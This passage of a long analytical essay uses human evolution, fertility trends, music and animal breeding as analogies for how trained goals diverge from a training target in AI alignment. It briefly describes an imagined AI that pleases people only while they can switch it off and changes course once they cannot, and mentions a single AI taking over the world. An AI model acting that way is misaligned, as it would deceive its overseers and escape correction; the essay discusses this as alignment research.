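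Sotala is therefore right that limiting births is not new, although examples from three peoples cannot establish that foragers always did it. More importantly, smaller families in the past do not show that today's small families serve fitness, because limiting births can raise or lower fitness. A !Kung mother who delays her next child may end up with more surviving children, whereas people in the Uppsala cohort who stopped at two usually ended up with fewer descendants.

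### Falling birth rates

Liu and Lummaa describe a fall from more than four children per woman to about two, which began in Africa only about three decades before they wrote. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) uses figures showing that women worldwide had an average of 2.52 children in 2010–2015. The United Nations' projection method at the time had this falling to 1.82 by the end of the century, below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists agree in expecting the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

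The average number of children women have is an unreliable guide to how many they want. One woman may want three but have only one because she met her partner late or could not afford a larger home. Another may want only one. The two look the same in birth records, but the first woman's small family reflects her circumstances more than her goals. Where people have fewer children than they want, birth records understate their interest in having children.

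A birth rate could not show whether people cared about genetic fitness, even if everyone had the number of children they wanted, because wanting children is different from wanting copies of one's genes. A woman who cared only about fitness would have a fourth child if she could raise it without harming the prospects of the other three.

### Forecasts of a recovery

Selection should eventually favour inherited traits that lead people to have larger families under modern conditions. Collins and Page included this effect in a forecast. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but the average child comes from a family with (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4, or 2.5, children. Children from large families are overrepresented in the next generation, and if they inherit some of their parents' tendency to have many children, the birth rate will rise.

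The rise depends on heritability, h², the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. If the average family has f children and the average child comes from a family of θ, the model's expected change over one generation is

change in f = h² × (θ − f)

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, so θ is always f + 1. They set h² at 0.3, near the middle of the published estimates. Under these assumptions, the birth rate should rise by about 0.3 children per generation once a country's initial decline is over.

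Under this model, the world average is 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without heritability. Europe's rises from 1.83 to 2.46. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion and shows no tendency to level off.

Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before birth rates fell and 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. They suggest that new conditions, possibly including better contraception, made genetic differences matter more. This fits the suggestion that selection had little opportunity to strengthen the wish for children before people could easily avoid pregnancy.

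Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the model makes birth rates rise continually in countries where they have finished falling. Birth rates in developed countries had not done this over the previous half-century. In the equation above, f + 1 exceeds f whether the average is three children or one, so nothing in the culture or economy can keep the birth rate down in the model. The economist Robin Hanson similarly notes in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that the forecast assumes birth rates would otherwise soon stop falling, at a level near replacement.

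Arenberg and colleagues also find that birth rates are falling among the groups that were expected to drive the recovery. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, which were defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

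Even a group that keeps its birth rate above replacement can shrink if too many of its children leave. In a simple model that counts only women, the high-fertility group grows by itself only if

daughters per woman × share of daughters who stay in the group > 1

Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters remain in the high-fertility group, so each woman leaves 0.96 daughters in the group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. The population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women but still shrinks by a little over 1 per cent per generation.

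This shows that inheritance doesn't guarantee a recovery in family size. Whether one happens depends on whether selection for larger families works faster than the social changes that make families smaller. A recovery also wouldn't mean that people had come to value inclusive fitness. Selection might strengthen the wish for a baby or favour people who are careless with contraception, and neither requires caring about nieces or gene copies.

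### Human numbers as an alignment success

Despite low birth rates, there are billions of people, far more than there are gorillas or chimpanzees. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that human evolution is therefore a case of successful alignment. He measures success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species.

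According to Cannell, alignment would have failed if brains had become clever enough to thwart evolution and the species had died out as a result. Such failures might have left ruins built by intelligent animals that then stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. He accepts that most individuals do not reason about fitness. He thinks that a brain that did so would probably have worked badly, and that Soares's complaint about condoms therefore criticizes a detail of a successful design.

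Cannell also disputes the claim that people never pursue the target. He points to nobles who cared about their bloodlines and to an imagined Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the Sumerian wants something closely related to inclusive fitness, and that whether this is good enough depends on what he becomes able to do. If he could, he might happily move his family from DNA to computers, which would raise the same dispute as replacing a child's DNA.

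### Relative frequency and total count

The main reply to Cannell is that natural selection favours gene variants that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large populations. The commenter TekhneMakre illustrated the difference with two genes. Gene A, like the trunk in Sotala's tree example, helps its carriers but makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce a little less. Gene B harms its carriers but helps the species as a whole.

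Here is a version with numbers, in which each organism has one parent.

| | Offspring when the gene is rare | Offspring when the gene is almost universal |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier of gene A | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Non-carrier of gene A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Carrier of gene B | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Non-carrier of gene B | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Carriers of A always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so A spreads until everyone has it. Each organism then leaves 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. If everyone carried B, the population would grow by a fifth every generation. But non-carriers would always leave more offspring than carriers, so B would disappear. A breeder who wanted the largest possible population would instead keep B and remove A.

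TekhneMakre granted that selection comes closer to favouring a larger total number of copies, but only while a species still has room to expand.

Cannell answered that a gene like A can destroy the group that carries it, and that selection among larger groups has produced defences against such genes. He also said his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans are successful by any reasonable one. TekhneMakre replied that selection among genes within a species shaped human brains, and that it is much stronger than selection among species.

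Cannell's second answer doesn't work for relative frequency. The shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100 per cent whatever the size of the population, so one family's variants can become more common only if others become rarer. Humanity as a whole cannot score well or badly on this measure, so population size is not evidence that humans are aligned with it. The test is whether individuals spread their own variants as well as they could.

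In a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre argued that most people obviously don't spread their genes as much as they could, since they could have more children or donate sperm. He also expected that many would be revolted by a humanity made entirely of copies of themselves. Cannell considered individual failures irrelevant because selection works by letting some individuals succeed while others fail, and in many species only a few breed. It makes no difference to selection whether an animal dies young or chooses not to breed.

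The distinction between failing to breed and choosing not to matters for what the animal wants. A stag that fights for mates and loses was trying to breed, but a person who could easily have another child and prefers not to has some other aim. Cannell's critics are asking about goals, whereas he is measuring results. Humans can have been a great success by his measure while valuing many things other than fitness.

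By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had conceded that it makes little sense to call people misaligned with evolution, since evolution doesn't plan ahead or prefer some futures to others. He proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for when a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The term keeps the part of the argument about added goals without treating natural selection as a designer with intentions.

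Cannell draws a hopeful but limited lesson for AI. He argues that individual departures from the target tend to cancel out in a large population, and that the same may be true of many AI systems developed side by side. It would not be true of a single system that took over the world. He compares that case to one medieval person suddenly gaining magical powers, and puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent.

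### Existence as the target

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023) answers the usual accusation that people who cared about spreading their genes would use their present wealth to raise families of fifty. Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks at the bottoms of mountains and ideas that people remember. By that standard humanity may be doing "staggeringly well", because it has a chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting for a very long time. She finds this surprising, given that selection shaped people through rough urges suited to the distant past.

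One commenter objected that she had brought back group selection under another name. Selection will favour individuals, such as carriers of gene A, whose share of their group keeps growing, even if they are driving the group to extinction. Another commenter pointed out that staying alive and gaining territory are useful for almost any goal. A civilization devoted to music would want to survive and acquire resources, as would one devoted to having children. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence that people want what selection favoured.

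Grace's measure also makes success too easy. If genes, tools and ideas all count, a childless composer whose songs survive for a thousand years counts as successful. This might be a good description of what she cares about, but her brain did not evolve through genetic selection for lasting songs.

### Numbers and motives

A species can have very high fitness without caring about it. A commenter under Cannell's post suggested measuring evolutionary success by total body mass, and noted that cattle would then be the only mammals ahead of humans. Cattle are this successful because people want milk and beef.

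Much of the growth in human numbers has a similar explanation. If couples have six children and only two survive to have children themselves, the population stays the same size. If couples have three and nearly all survive, it grows by about half in each generation, even though each couple has half as many children. Parents want their children to live because they love them, and they would welcome a vaccine whether or not they cared about having descendants. TekhneMakre similarly argues that people develop technology for many reasons, and that the power it gives them can lead to larger populations.

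People who care about descendants can have few or none. A couple may spend their savings on fertility treatment that fails. Another couple may want many descendants and mistakenly expect two well-educated children to produce more grandchildren than five children would. Both couples would lower the national birth rate, as would couples who want other things more and couples who have never wanted children.

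## Art, music and other pursuits with no obvious reproductive use

Sweet food nourished people's ancestors, sex gave them children, and high-status men had somewhat more children than other men. Music and mathematics have no such obvious connection to reproduction. If people want them for their own sake, and selection never favoured wanting them, then optimization can add goals that have no link to its target, and someone who knew only the target would have little hope of predicting those goals.

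An activity that does nothing for reproduction can still satisfy an older desire. A violinist may practise because she wants to be admired, which makes music a means to status. She may mostly enjoy the company of the other players, in which case an old drive is directed at something new. Or a love of music may have helped our ancestors reproduce in ways that are no longer obvious, which would make it another proxy for reproduction.

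A goal is invented, and not merely a proxy, if it meets three conditions:

1. People want it for its own sake.
2. The want is separate from older wants, so people would not be just as content with something else that satisfied those older wants equally well.
3. The want did not become common because people who had it left more descendants.

Suppose an hour of the violin and an hour of chess would bring a woman the same admiration, company and challenge. If she has no preference, she doesn't value music for its own sake. If she prefers the violin, either she values music for its own sake to some degree or it satisfies an older want missing from this list, such as a liking for soothing voices. Nobody has a complete list of these wants, so her preference supports the second condition but doesn't prove it. The third condition concerns history, and researchers disagree about why people began to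 make music.

### Song in every society

In *Universality and diversity in human song*, Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) searched a database of anthropologists' writings on 315 societies. They found descriptions of music in 309 and located descriptions for the other six elsewhere. They then gathered 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 traditional societies, chosen to cover the world's regions and to be mostly independent of one another historically. All 60 had songs with words. Musical behaviour varied about six times as much within a typical society as between societies.

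To find out when people sing, the researchers compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents. They identified the subject of each passage from topic labels assigned by human readers and, separately, from keywords. Both methods supported 14 of the 20 associations tested, including those with dance, healing and religious activity, and only one method supported each of the other six. The table shows five contexts that matter to theories of music's origin. The number in brackets is the number of passages expected if the context had no special connection with song.

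| Context | Song passages with the topic label | Song passages with the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting visitors | 360 (172) | 1,611 (1,084) |
| Infant care | 63 (44) | 688 (561) |
| Love | 158 (140) | 1,625 (804) |
| War | 264 (283) | 3,154 (2,254) |
| Group bonding | 141 (163) | 1,582 (1,424) |

The topic label for love actually covered the arranging of marriages, so it may have missed many love songs.

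How a song sounds also reflects what people use it for. Mehr and colleagues played songs from 86 societies to 29,357 website visitors, who guessed whether each was for dancing, soothing a baby, healing or expressing love. They were right 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 45.6 per cent of the lullabies but only 26.2 per cent of the love songs.

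These findings make it unlikely that music is a local custom that happened to spread, but an activity can be universal without selection having favoured it. People in every society carry water in containers, and we can explain this without supposing that they inherit a liking for containers. Mehr and colleagues leave open whether musical ability evolved for music, is a by-product of other abilities, or is a mixture of the two. Their team included Steven Pinker, who had argued that music is a by-product, and Luke Glowacki, who later argued that it evolved for social bonding.

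### Rival accounts of music's origin

Pinker argued in 1997 that music is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. He compared it to cheesecake, which people enjoy because it concentrates the fat and sugar they evolved to like. Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021), in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, treat this as the null hypothesis. The best support for it is that many of the abilities music relies on have other uses. People need to pick out one sound among many, follow the rise and fall of speech and respond to emotional cries even if they never sing.

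The main objection to the by-product account is that music takes a lot of time and effort. If it brought no benefit, selection should have favoured people who cared less about it. A defender of Pinker can reply that a mutation reducing the love of music might also have made people worse at listening to speech or to a crying child, and that this harm would have outweighed the time and effort saved.

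The courtship account goes back to Darwin, who suggested that music first evolved "for the sake of charming the opposite sex". Geoffrey Miller proposed its modern form in 2000, in which musical skill advertises a potential mate's quality. Birdsong is the closest parallel. *Simultaneous Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of Musical Behavior* cites experiments in which recordings of males attracted female starlings, wrens and flycatchers. Female dunnocks responded most when they were fertile and the recording was a complex song by a dominant male.

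There is some evidence of a similar preference in people. *Musicality in human vocal communication* cites research in which women preferred composers of more complex music around the time of ovulation. But women might value this skill as a sign of intelligence, as they might value skill at chess, even if selection did not shape music for courtship. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* gives the usual objection that courtship does not explain why people sing at work, in mourning and in war rituals, or why children make music and people of all ages listen to it.

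Savage and colleagues propose that musical abilities evolved because they strengthened social bonds. A steady beat and distinct pitches make music predictable, which helps people sing and move together. Succeeding at this is rewarding, and the singers like each other more afterwards. Other primates bond by grooming, but music can bond a much larger group. On this account, courtship, soothing a baby and uniting a war party are all forms of bonding, so music never had one main function. They compare asking what music is for to asking whether vision evolved for finding food or for spotting predators.

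This breadth lets the account cover most of the contexts in which people sing, but also makes it hard to test. The neuroscientist Fritz (2021) calls the account a brilliant synthesis, but so sweeping that it will be challenging to prove or falsify. In the survey of song, the link with group bonding was weak, because the topic labels did not support it and the keywords exceeded chance by only about 11 per cent. That result may reflect what anthropologists write down more than what music does, since few of them would use words like "cohesion" to describe an evening of singing.

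Samuel Mehr, Max Krasnow, Gregory Bryant and Edward Hagen defended a different account in a companion article, *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* (2021). A credible signal is one that is hard to fake. A group that can sing and dance in close coordination has probably spent a long time together, so visitors can infer from its performance that it would make a strong ally or a dangerous enemy. A parent who sings to a baby shows that the baby has the parent's attention.

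The survey fits this account fairly well, because both methods linked song to greeting visitors and to infant care. But people also sing when they are alone or when everyone present already knows how strong the group is. The signal to the baby also may not be very hard to fake, since a tired parent can sing a familiar lullaby while thinking about something else.

Cultural evolution could also have produced music without any natural selection for it. People invent many tunes and repeat the ones they like, so the tunes that survive come to suit existing tastes very closely, as recipes do. This explains why music pleases people so much, but not why they enjoy patterned sound in the first place, which requires another account, such as Pinker's.

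Savage and colleagues suggest that people invented early forms of music, that these strengthened social bonds, and that selection then favoured people who were better at making music and more motivated to make it. Similarly, once some populations kept herds for milk, selection favoured adults who could digest it. Savage and colleagues think this happened repeatedly with music, as each new musical practice changed the conditions under which the next abilities evolved.

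The accounts differ in what kind of goal they make of a love of music.

| Account | What a love of music would be |
|---|---|
| By-product | An invented goal if music has a weight of its own, otherwise an old drive with a new object |
| Courtship display | A proxy for success in mating |
| Social bonding | A proxy for strong relationships, though perhaps an invention at first |
| Credible signalling | A proxy for strong alliances and parental care |
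| Cultural evolution alone | The same as on the by-product account |

Music can be an invented goal today only if the by-product account or the purely cultural account is right, and even then it may not be one. If singing pleases people only because it triggers their liking for friendly voices, for example, then they want friendly voices, and music satisfies that want as sucralose satisfies the want for sweetness.

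Researchers are still proposing evolutionary functions for music. *The adaptive role of musicality in human evolution* describes a model of romantic love in which Bamford and colleagues try to reconcile the bonding and credible signalling explanations, and Jordania's proposal that musicality helped protect early humans from predators. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* (2026) proposes that music helped humans defend themselves against predators, obtain food and prepare for war.

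### People who take no pleasure in music

Some people enjoy other things but not music, a condition researchers call specific musical anhedonia. According to McGill University, three to five per cent of people have it. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, 2014) describes a group of healthy people who perceived music normally and responded normally to winning money, but gave pleasant music low ratings and had no automatic bodily response to it.

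*Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* compared the brain activity of three groups of 15 people who differed in how much they enjoyed music. While listening to music, the group that did not enjoy it had less activity than the others in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Their activity there was normal when they gambled for money. The neuroscientist Marco-Pallarés told Neuroscience News that the reward circuit works in these people, and that the problem is its poor connection to the regions that process sound.

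A person with this condition could still gain admiration or friends by playing in a band, but lacks the pleasure that other people get from the music itself. This is good evidence that most people want music for its own sake. It also suggests that this want is partly separate from other wants, because it can be absent while they remain.

The want may be broader than a want for music, though. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes one person, BW, who reported a lack of pleasure on 90.9 per cent of the questions about sounds in a questionnaire on everyday physical pleasures, compared with 19.6 per cent for the control group. BW was close to average on the other questions, so BW apparently lacked pleasure in sound generally. The pleasure of music also has more than one part. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* reports that people with musical anhedonia still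 feel that urge, and an earlier brain-imaging study from the same laboratory linked pleasure more to reward networks and the urge to move more to motor networks.

None of this shows whether selection favoured the connection between hearing and reward because of music. The connection could have evolved because it made people enjoy the voices of their parents and friends, and music could have begun to activate it later.

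### Why heritability does not show adaptation

Enjoyment of music also varies among people without this condition, and part of the variation is genetic. In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from 9,169 Swedish twins, including 2,305 complete pairs. Scores for musical enjoyment correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genetic variants that differ between people. From this the researchers estimated a heritability of 54 per cent.

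Bignardi and colleagues also measured how well the twins could tell melodies, pitches and rhythms apart, and how strongly the twins responded to rewards in general. About 70 per cent of the genetic influence on musical enjoyment was separate from the genetic influence on these two traits. Musical ability had its strongest genetic correlation, 0.49, with enjoyment of the social side of music. The researchers note that this could fit the social bonding account.

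The enjoyment of music is 54 per cent heritable, but this does not show that selection favoured it. Heritability concerns only the differences between people. Selection certainly favoured having two hands, yet the heritability of having two hands is low, because nearly everyone is born with two and people who have only one have usually lost the other in an accident. Reading ability is quite heritable, although writing is only a few thousand years old and most people's ancestors could not read until recently.

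Selection can lower heritability. If an allele for loving music were so useful that everyone came to carry it, the allele would no longer contribute to differences between people, so it would not count toward the heritability estimate. Bignardi and colleagues point out that virtually every human trait is partly heritable and that estimates can change with the population and its environment.

They consider their results consistent with selection having acted separately on the perception and the enjoyment of music. The results would be equally consistent with the enjoyment being a by-product. People who inherited a stronger connection between hearing and reward would enjoy music more, whether the connection had evolved for music or for speech.

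### Old drives and new actions

Sotala and Gao, who disagreed about selection's target, also disagreed about what art shows. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala lists making art among the desires that selection gave people, along with sex and having children. He thinks people still act on the same desires, though culture affects how much weight each one gets. Computer games, for example, appeal to old desires to pass the time, enjoy a good story, socialize and feel competent. He argues that people who claim modern behaviour has departed completely from what selection favoured must implicitly assume that drives such as making art are new.

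Gao replied that he had never heard anyone claim this. He thinks the drive to make art is old and only its consequences have changed. Drawing on cave walls might once have helped people tell each other where food was, while today the same drive might lead someone to turn down a better-paid job to become a painter.

He made the same point about an imagined AI system that wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. The system would have wanted squiggles from the start, and would have pleased people because they could turn it off if it didn't. Once they could no longer turn it off, it would behave very differently, even though its goal had not changed.

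Painting on canvas is still much like painting on rock, so this example doesn't show how far an old drive can take people from what their ancestors did. Gao answered that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. Blinking is at one extreme, because the drive and the action are hardly distinguishable. Abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other, and people have to work out for themselves how to act on them. Curiosity once led people to test which plants were edible, and now leads them to read books, launch rockets and study abstract mathematics.

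Gao's best example is the eradication of smallpox. For nearly all of human history nobody could have eradicated a disease, and many people regarded diseases as punishments from the gods. Gao thinks curiosity, altruism and the fear of death were enough to motivate eradication once people understood how diseases spread and could manufacture vaccines. An observer might have thought instead that a drive to eradicate diseases had appeared from nowhere in the last few generations.

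Sotala agreed that the same drives can produce very different actions, but doubted that this amounts to a radical departure from people's original values. Ancient people who heard about a group that used powerful magic to destroy a disease forever might have wondered why the group helped strangers, but they would have understood the wish to be rid of the disease. Polynesian sailors would have understood the voyage to the Moon, and Babylonians, who knew the quadratic formula by 1600 BC, might have enjoyed modern mathematics. He suggested that an AI system whose drives carried over to new situations in this way would generally still please its makers.

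Both men therefore explain new behaviour without new drives. This weakens the case for invented goals, because a strange new activity is no longer evidence of an invented goal. Sotala's reassurance is less convincing, because ancient people could understand modern ones through the drives they shared, and developers and an AI system might not share any. An ancient listener who sympathized with the story about smallpox was also judging it by human wants rather than by inclusive fitness, so the sympathy shows only that those wants have lasted.

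The exchange also does not settle where the drive to make art came from. Sotala assumes that selection favoured it, which Pinker denied in the case of music. If Pinker was right, people may have wanted music for as long as they have had it, even though selection never favoured that desire.

### Mathematics

Mathematics meets the third condition more clearly than music does. Abstract mathematics is only a few thousand years old, and very few people have practised it, so selection can hardly have spread a specific love of theorems.

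Some people pursue it as a means to status, for prizes or a professorship. A retired engineer who works on problems every evening and shows nobody the results presumably isn't after status. He meets the first condition if he would still want to solve the problems even if doing so could bring him nothing else.

The second condition is the difficult one, because his interest in mathematics may be curiosity directed at a new object. Holm and Schrater (2024), in *Novelty seeking is neither necessary nor sufficient for curiosity or creativity*, suggest that curiosity and creativity both reflect an epistemic drive, a drive to gain knowledge. That describes a mathematician who spends ten years on one old problem better than a taste for novelty does. If knowledge is all the engineer wants, he should be just as happy studying beetles, as long as he would learn as much. If he would be sorry to give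 up mathematics for beetles, he probably values it partly for its own sake.

Many people who love mathematics would surely be sorry to study beetles instead. They might say that beetles cannot offer the same certainty or elegance, but one could then describe certainty and elegance as further objects of curiosity or of an old taste for order. A broad enough list of old drives can explain any new interest, but the broader the drives, the less they help predict what people will want. For example, an observer who knew only that selection had produced curious animals could not have predicted number theory.

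### Religious celibacy

Catholic priests, monks and nuns and many Buddhist monks commit to a life without sex or children. Celibacy directly prevents reproduction, whereas a composer can still have a large family. It might still raise inclusive fitness if a celibate son leaves more land or food for his siblings. By Hamilton's rule, a monk who would otherwise have raised two children would have to enable his siblings to raise more than four extra ones, because he is half as related to a niece or nephew (1/4) as to his own child (1/2). His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they gain if his siblings raise more than two extra. Selection could therefore favour parents who send a son to a monastery even when it would not favour a son who wanted to go.

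That would explain the parents' behaviour, but a monk may have his own reasons. In some communities celibacy brings respect, a secure living or authority, so he may value it for the status. He may also hope for life after death or want to please a God he loves. Old drives, such as the fear of death and devotion to a protector, would then have a new object. In both cases celibacy is a means to something else, and he would have no reason to continue if he came to believe it achieved nothing.

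Some people might continue anyway, and Sotala's view of how values develop suggests how. He thinks that people have fairly constant deep values, such as love, respect and power, and that the strategies they learn for obtaining these become part of what they find beautiful or disgusting. His example is a tribal warrior who fought to win respect and came to find a peaceful life contemptible. In the same way, a novice might accept celibacy for the sake of his community and later find chastity beautiful in itself.

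Sotala would probably still call this a learned strategy, because he expects such attitudes to change if people find other ways to get what they originally wanted. The warrior might come to accept modern society once he saw that he could earn respect there. To test whether a monk's celibacy is such a strategy, suppose he learns that his community would respect him just as much if he married, and that his God has no preference. If he loses interest in celibacy, it was a means. If he still prefers it, and not merely from habit or dislike of change, he wants it for its own sake.

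Such a monk would meet all three conditions. Selection may well have favoured people who readily adopted the values of those around them, but that is different from favouring a love of celibacy, which he learned during his lifetime. No one knows how many monks would meet these conditions. The engineer who would not exchange numbers for beetles is a more ordinary candidate, though curiosity may explain more of his interest. Music is the most widespread of the three pursuits, and most people clearly enjoy it for its own sake. But it counts as an invented goal only if selection did not favour that enjoyment, and the evidence does not yet show whether it did.

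## Animals bred for chosen traits

Animal breeders decide which traits they want, whereas nobody decided what natural selection would reward in human ancestors. Breeders choose which animals have young, compare the young with what they wanted, and can change how they choose if the result disappoints them. If bred animals still come to want things that their breeders did not choose, natural selection's lack of foresight cannot be the only reason wants differ from what selection rewards.

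The trait a breeder selects for can differ from the result the breeder wants. For example, a shepherd who wants his flock protected may breed from the dogs that bark most at strangers. This selects for barking, but a dog can bark at strangers without caring what happens to the sheep.

### Foxes chosen for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk. He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats common in domestic animals. His colleague Lyudmila Trut describes the first forty years of the work in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

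The team started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month until six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then graded the foxes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation some foxes whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, so the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". By the 1990s the team allowed only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females to breed. The team didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes.

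The figure for the sixth generation comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others come from Trut.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to the experimenter. Breeders predict the effect of selection with the same kind of equation that Collins and Page used for family size:

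change per generation = h² × (chosen parents' average − population average)

If the heritability (h²) of tameness is 0.35 and the chosen parents score 2 points above average, their pups should score about 0.7 points above average. Ten generations of equally effective selection would add about 7 points.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) rejects the popular story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. The founders descended from foxes that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had bred since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur industry supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928, and a photograph from 1922 shows him holding a farm fox. Belyaev then picked unusually calm animals from this stock, so he was strengthening a friendliness that already existed, which helps explain why the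 foxes changed so fast. When he tried wild river otters instead, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

Most of the criticism concerns the foxes' looks. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, but the Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for such patches. Chance can also produce large differences between small populations, and researchers who expected patches and floppy ears may have unconsciously favoured foxes that had them. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the critics' criteria too restrictive. Neither side disputes that the foxes' behaviour changed, and Lord and colleagues call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics.

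The foxes became friendly to people, but not necessarily to each other. Trut reports that pups in a group snarl fiercely at one another as they compete for their handler's attention. The test may have encouraged this, because in one part pups loose in an enclosure could approach either the experimenter or another pup, and a pup that preferred people would have scored well.

Whether these foxes' goals omit the selection target depends on how one describes the target, as with Sotala's pale moths. If it was friendliness to people, the elite foxes acquired it, and many seem to want human contact for its own sake. But no fox has ever wanted a high score, so their goals omit the target if it was the score that decided whose genes survived.

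### What dogs want from people

Many owners believe that their dogs care about them. Dogs are less clear evidence about deliberate selection than foxes, because nobody knows how much of the early domestication of dogs people intended. Trut mentions that wolves may have begun it themselves by moving into a new niche near humans.

vonHoldt, Shuldiner and colleagues (2017), in *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability*, looked for a genetic basis for dogs' friendliness. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack a stretch of DNA on one copy of chromosome 7. They usually have some intellectual disability and are exceptionally sociable. An earlier comparison of dogs and wolves had found signs of selection near the matching stretch of dog DNA. According to a review by Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), *WBSCR Locus*,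 the 2017 study found 89 structural variants there, all of them insertions of mobile DNA. Four were reliably associated with how strongly social stimuli held a dog's attention. vonHoldt and colleagues hypothesize that selection during domestication favoured variants linked to extreme sociability.

These variants relate to a dog's interest in people, which is different from concern for their welfare. A dog that loves company and a dog that wants its owner to be well will both run to the door when she comes home, so a breeder who keeps the most affectionate puppy in each litter favors both equally.

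It is easy to test whether a dog wants its owner's company, which is the proxy. If she is working in the next room and her welfare is the same whether the door is open or closed, a dog that whines to be let in wants her company. Testing whether the dog wants her welfare, the target, is harder because her welfare would have to change while her company, voice and smell stayed the same. She might forget to take her medicine at work, for example, but the dog has no way of knowing that. Dogs often approach people who are crying, but they may be responding to the sound, much as a tongue responds to sucralose.

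The genetic evidence supports a liking for human company, but leaves open whether dogs also care about human welfare. The human syndrome does not settle this, because a person can seek out others with or without caring how they fare. Breeders can choose only among the animals they have, and they may never have had much concern for human welfare to select for. It's hard to see how a wolf would have come to care whether a human was well, and much easier to imagine a wolf that tolerated people or was curious about them.

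### Hens, broilers and what breeders did not ask for

Breeders can measure egg production exactly, but a hen's output depends partly on how she treats the birds around her. Suppose that nine hens share a cage and that each would lay 200 eggs a year if they left one another alone. If one hen bullies the others away from the food, she lays 220 and they lay 190 each, so a breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully. In a cage of nine bullies, each hen gains 20 eggs by bullying but loses 10 to each of the other eight, so she lays 140, and the cage's total falls from 1,800 to 1,260. Like gene A in TekhneMakre's example, bullying spreads although it makes every hen worse off.

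William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages instead. Starting in 1982, he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. In results published in 1996, yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the fourth. Eggs per hen originally placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived about twice as long.

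Muir and his colleague James Craig also compared these hens with a commercial strain that breeders had selected mainly on individual performance. In crowded cages, with beaks untrimmed, most of the commercial hens died during the trial, while most of Muir's survived. The two strains had different ancestors, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference, and the fall in mortality within Muir's own line is better evidence of its effect.

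Both breeding rules rewarded eggs, but one also rewarded harm to other hens, while the other penalized it. Neither made hens care about egg totals. Muir's hens may not have cared about their cage-mates either, since a hen that feels less urge to peck helps her neighbours as much as one that wants them to live.

Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, show that a want can persist after it stops being useful. Breeders selected them for fast growth, and a chick that eats more can grow faster. Most broilers go to slaughter at around six weeks, so a large appetite suits the farmer throughout their lives. The birds that produce the next generation inherit the same appetite, but they have to stay healthy and fertile for about a year. If they eat as much as they like, they become obese, go lame more often and produce fewer chicks. Farmers therefore ration them severely, often to less than half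 of what they would choose to eat, and the birds are hungry for much of their lives.

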